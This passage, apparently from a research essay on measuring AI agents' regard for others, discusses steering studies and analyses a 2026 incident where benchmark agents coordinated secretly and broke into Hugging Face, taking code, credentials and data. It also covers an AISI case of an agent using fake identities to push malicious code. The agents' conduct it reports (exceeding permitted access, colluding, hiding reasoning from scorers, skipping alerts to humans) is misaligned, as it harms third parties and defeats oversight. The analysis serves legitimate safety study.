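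The bias also appears outside donations. When users asked GPT-5.5 to pick one of two leisure activities at random, how often it picked an activity correlated at 0.82 with how much it had said it liked that activity. When the model could use a clock as a source of random digits, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often read the clock before deciding which digits meant which activity. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. In an exploratory experiment, models also worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the person receiving it. Such help or neglect would be easy to miss in a transcript, because the models are equally polite in both cases.

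These results don't identify the motive precisely. In the estimation task, the bias was at or near its highest when the only thing at stake was whether the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked, so the models may have been looking after the user as much as promoting good causes. Telling the models that the prompt was an evaluation reduced the bias on average, which suggests that tests could also underestimate hidden concern for others when models know they are being tested. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tasks on Claude models, so the tasks may expose Claude's biases better than those of other models.

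The same gap between reasons and causes affects tests of kindness. Opus gave more to recipients labelled as Opus, but when Cassel and colleagues checked 510 transcripts with Claude recipients, 71% contained no mention of the recipient's identity and 3% contained a denial that it had any influence. When agents protected experimental subjects, they gave a welfare reason in 40% of cases, a practical reason such as validity in 22% and no reason in 38%. Whether an agent gave a welfare reason is not enough to tell whether a protection was kind.

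An agent's stated reasons are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence of its motive. If A writes that it shared because B's deadline was close, the evaluator can move the deadline and see whether A still shares. If A shares just as often when the deadline is a month away, the deadline wasn't the reason.

### Features linked to giving

Neither a model's actions nor its explanations are enough to establish its motive, so some researchers look inside the model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* examines Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as it divides $100 with a stranger. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as sadness or the word "half", and researchers can turn each one up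 or down.

With no persona, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. The researchers looked for features that differed between these two prompts in the same direction across nine pairs of wordings, and kept the 2,048 strongest (0.024% of all features).

The researchers then ran the generous prompt but set some features to the values they had taken under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Changing a similar number that were more active in tasks about associations and sentiment reduced it by 1.0 point, and changing random features from the rest of the 2,048 by 0.6 points. So the first group of features influences giving and isn't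 merely correlated with it.

The researchers also combined both groups of features into a single direction and added it while the model answered a neutral prompt, a technique called steering. Adding the direction moved gifts towards an even split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The effect carried over to other games. In the trust game, where money sent to a partner triples and the partner may return some, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% when the direction was added and 2.8% when it was subtracted.

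To get their direction, which they call a persona vector, Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5 7B answer 50 moral dilemmas with instructions to be altruistic or not, and took the average difference in activity at one layer. With the vector added at three times its normal size, the model gave $55 of $100 in the dictator game, up from $15. Subtracting the vector reduced giving only slightly, and beyond twice the normal size the model began to offer more again. When the vector was extremely strong, whether it was added or subtracted, the model's reasoning stopped matching its choices and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

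### Concern for the recipient or a generous style

In both studies, changing the model's internal activity changed how much it gave. But the altered activity could represent either how the recipient fares or a style of answering that splits things evenly and sounds warm.

One result from the Llama study favours the second reading. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Adding the "generous" direction raised the lowest offer the model would accept. An agent with a positive w should accept any offer, because rejecting it hurts both players. A higher minimum fits a preference for even splits much better than concern for the other player.

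Some of the features may also be closely tied to the answer itself. The researchers labelled features by the words they make more likely, so a feature promoting "zero" counts as self-interested and one promoting "split" or "50" as fair. Changing these features had large effects, while changing features for words like "hate" or "fun" had little. As a control, they applied the direction to three arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change, so it doesn't alter every number the model writes. But puzzles with one right answer might not reveal a slight bias towards 50. Dividing money between one's own present and future would be a closer comparison. The study includes such a test but only plots the result, without giving the numbers.

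The cluster suggests a more direct test. The evaluator steers A and then changes what sharing does for B:

| Effect of sharing on B | A with w = 1 | A with a generous style |
|---|---|---|
| B's jobs run (+6) | Shares, 15 against 10 | Shares |
| B has left (0) | Fills the queue, 10 against 9 | Shares |
| A faulty job starts and damages B's results (−4) | Fills the queue, 10 against 5 | Shares |

If steering makes A share in all three cases, it has added a habit of giving. If it makes A share only in the first, it has probably increased w, the weight A puts on B's payoff. Varying the exchange rate allows a similar check. The Llama study multiplied gifts by 4 in one version of the dictator game and by 0.25 in another. An agent with a constant w gives in the first version if w is above 1/4 and in the second only if w is above 4, so a moderate increase in w should mainly affect giving in the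 first.

A representation of B's welfare should also change when A has nothing to decide, for example when the operator cancels B's jobs while A is idle. It should be distinct from A's expectations of B. Sun and Zhang built a separate vector for expecting others to be altruistic, and it changed the model's predictions about others more than the altruism vector did. The distinction matters in the trust game because even a selfish player sends more if it expects more back.

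Even when steering changes behaviour as expected, a different trait may be the cause. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a direction extracted for one property may overlap with a direction for another property that affects behaviour directly, such as the tendency to refuse. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model with features for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming. A supposed altruism direction could similarly contain politeness or eagerness to please. The evaluator should also steer with directions for those traits, at the same strength, and check whether A shares just as much.

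### Larger models

Both studies of giving used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the agents companies now deploy. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) altered evaluation awareness in models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, but leaves open whether its method would work on the largest models, where a concept may be spread more widely and mixed up with others. Heidari and colleagues found a hint that steering has less effect on larger models. It raised the rate at which models talked about being tested by up to 0.7 points on a three-point scale in the 7-billion version of Olmo 3, but only about 0.2 in the 32-billion version. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that steering still works on some large models, but it concerned evaluation awareness, not altruism.

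A direction that controls a quick answer may have little influence on one the model reasons about first. The Llama model had to reply with a single number, whereas recent agents may write pages before they act. Reasoning made a large difference for one model in HarvestBench, which was far more willing to drive over animals with reasoning turned off. To test whether the direction still has an effect when a model reasons, researchers would need to steer a large reasoning model while it takes the three versions of the cluster test. If the model's weights are private, only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can do that.

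## Judging a real incident

An evaluator who has tested one agent's conduct toward one recipient can report the result in four lines. For the cluster they might read:

- A's full queue left B 6 worse off than sharing would have. Confidence is high, because the scheduler logged every job.
- A knew that B was waiting. Confidence is high, because A had just opened the list of B's jobs.
- A did not aim at B's loss. Confidence is moderate, because A still filled the queue in 18 of 20 reruns in which B was going to lose anyway.
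- A's welfare weight for B is below 1/6. Confidence is moderate, because A may have been obeying an instruction.

Each line has its own evidence and degree of confidence, and a careful evaluator adds which log or rerun would change the answer. Confidence is high when no other explanation fits well, moderate when one other remains plausible, and low when several fit about equally. Each recipient gets its own set of four lines, so the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 needs at least two sets, one for the company and one for the other agents.

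### The incident and its records

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit known weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

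METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasoning. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered some of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked some of the commands, apparently as small tests. OpenAI could redact the published report.

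An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motive, and here they come partly through another model's summary. However, the agents expected an automated scorer to check their actions for cheating and seemed to assume it would not read their reasoning, so they had less cause to disguise it. This makes their stated reasons somewhat more credible than usual.

### What the agents did to Hugging Face

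Hugging Face had given the agents no right to enter its systems, so the obvious baseline is that they stayed out. Compared with that, the harm was serious. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers, which process its datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories, took credentials and some internal data, and copied portions of private datasets into public repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's code, but it never went live.

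Calculating an amount for this would require Hugging Face's records of the repair work. The owners of the private datasets and the users whose credentials the agents used are separate recipients with their own losses. The amount would also be for the whole group, and dividing it among the 700 would be a further step.

Many of the agents knew they were in Hugging Face's systems. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. An early account in Fortune (2026) claimed that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", citing Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's remark describes the agent's aim, and it could be true of an agent that knew whose systems it was in.

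A few agents also thought about the consequences for others. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another had a key that could delete or restart the company's machines and decided that doing either would be unethical, though it kept exploring. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. These cases don't show that most agents foresaw harm, because an agent can recognise that it lacks permission without working out what the owner could lose. METR also based its general statement about what agents understood on only 10 to 30 transcripts.

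METR had its analysis model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Agents could have more than one label. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as wanting credentials or shared infrastructure. It classed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions.

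The disagreement matters little in the Hugging Face case, because on both accounts the agents wanted information. If a thief had stolen the same private data the day before and kept it, Hugging Face would already have suffered the loss, but the agents would have had just as much reason to break in. Having a copy of the scorer's code, however, would have removed most agents' main reason for breaking in. By the guarantee test, access was therefore a means, and the company's loss was a side effect that at least some agents foresaw.

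The agents' behaviour fits this reading. One of the main organisers sent agents to look at Hugging Face's systems, hoping that they might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when the agents found no connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may simply have run out of budget. Agents also turned to the board mostly when they had no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

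Hugging Face could reply that having strangers in its private files is itself the harm, in which case the harm was a means. This is the closeness problem again. The finding should state both that the agents aimed at access and that some foresaw the loss that came with it.

In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026, by contrast, the agent tried to change a particular person's decision. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent under test researched the maintainers of a public software project and used fake identities to press one of them to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

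The agents' welfare weight for Hugging Face was probably low, since they accepted a large loss to the company for a vague hope of learning something useful. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Sending an alert would have taken little effort, but it might have ended the group's access.

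Nothing in METR's account suggests spite, but its investigators didn't look for it. The twelve kinds of behaviour they searched for in the transcripts did not include damage that brought the agents no advantage.

| Question | Finding on Hugging Face | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large was the harm? | Serious, with private code, data and credentials taken | High on what happened, low on the amount | Repair records, and logs of who opened the republished data |
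| Did the agents foresee it? | Many knew they had no permission, and some foresaw harm | High on permission, moderate on harm | A random sample of attackers' transcripts, read by people |
| Did they aim at it? | They aimed at access, and the loss was a side effect | Moderate | Reruns with the scorer's code supplied, in which agents attack a mock company anyway |
| What weight did its welfare have? | Low, with no sign of spite | Moderate on low, low on the absence of spite | Logs of pointless damage, or reruns in which agents take an equally good route that spares the company |

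### What the agents did for one another

The agents shared files, tools and discoveries, and METR thinks they reached some results that no single agent could have. But each agent's goal was a passing score, and it is doubtful that sharing helped with that, because by 13 July they had found no general way to fool the scorer.

The agents were also wrong about how the scorer worked. Within hours they had figured out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would disqualify any agent that had not obtained its answer in the intended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included that check, so the answers would have passed. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers, which was meant to protect the newcomers but may have kept them from passing.

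Some agents clearly meant to help others. Several left behind scripts that would report on the scorer after the agents had finished. A malfunctioning script could ruin the agent's own score, and the agent would never see the result. One reasoned that the information was "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." But METR's analysis model found a wish to help peers or strengthen the group in only 21 of the 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

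Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. Most of the evidence for altruism comes from these sacrifices, but many of the volunteers expected the scorer to fail them anyway, because they believed they had already seen a forbidden answer. One still had a very large budget and hesitated until others urged it on. It then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

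Suppose an experiment would lead to five extra passes among the other agents. A volunteer that gives up a 1% chance of passing should go ahead if 5w is greater than 0.01, that is, if w is greater than 0.002. Even an agent with a w of 0 has no reason to refuse if it thinks it has no chance of passing.

Agent 49903 had more at stake. It was over 90% sure its own answer was right, and it called off a planned experiment that it thought might carry a risk of more than 20%. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing and the experiment has a 20% chance of ruining that, the expected loss is 0.18 passes, and five extra passes would justify the experiment only if w were above 0.036. An agent with a w of 0.01 would therefore volunteer in the first case and withdraw in the second. The figure of five passes is invented, and 49903 also expected to learn little from the experiment, but the example shows that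 a very small weight could produce both decisions.

### Altruism and its rivals

An alternative explanation to altruism is that the agents regarded the whole group as themselves. Most were copies of one model, some had identical tasks, and they often wrote about "the collective". But their reasoning only partly fits this explanation. The volunteer with the large budget weighed information "for team" against the loss of "our chance", and agent 49903 also distinguished its own score from everyone else's.

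The agents may instead have been keeping to a joint policy. Even a selfish agent can gain from a rule that whoever has the least to lose runs the risky experiments, if it accepts the rule before knowing who that will be. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it to "please honor commit", and the first agent appealed to "continuity and fairness" before apparently agreeing. METR saw few explicit trades and no free-riding, which fits both a joint policy and altruism. The two explanations differ when the recipient could never have taken a turn, because an altruist would still help it, while an agent that was only keeping to the policy would have no reason to.

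Training is the explanation with the most direct evidence. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its review found that agents had, in rare cases during training, used improvised channels to work together without the official collaboration tool, and that training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit came from training with that tool. Some agents may also have taken messages on the board as orders. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

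Such a habit can still amount to a welfare weight. The three-case test would show whether the agents stop helping when their help does no good. Until someone runs it, the safest conclusion is that training made these agents cooperative, but it is unclear whether they valued one another's success.

| Question | Finding on the other agents | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large was the benefit? | Shared knowledge, but no clear gain in passes, and some volunteers lost their runs | Low | Scores of agents with the same tasks, with and without the board |
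| Did the agents foresee it? | Volunteers expected to help | High | Transcripts in which volunteers expected the experiments to reveal nothing |
| Did they aim at it? | Those who left scripts did, but most attackers mainly wanted information | High on the scripts, moderate on the attack | Reruns in which agents leave scripts even though the others already have the information |
| What weight did their welfare have? | Perhaps positive, but possibly tiny | Low | Reruns that vary the volunteer's own chances, the peers' gain and whether the peers are copies |

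### The difficulty of rerunning it

OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Reruns with GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier to arrange, but Sol accounted for only about 5% of the attackers and might behave differently from the research model.

OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use for their agents. This is useful to anyone deploying such agents, but it is little evidence of whether the agents care about Hugging Face, because the instructions encourage them to stay within bounds and an indifferent but obedient agent would comply. To measure concern, an evaluator should keep the instructions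 the same and change only how much Hugging Face would lose.

The reruns should also use many separate groups. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. But the agents were reading one another's messages, and at least one gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue, so their decisions can't be treated as independent. If the correlation between them was 0.5, then by the formula for repeated decisions within an episode, the 533 decisions provide about as much information as two independent ones. Twenty small groups that couldn't contact each other would give a much better estimate of how often such agents attack.
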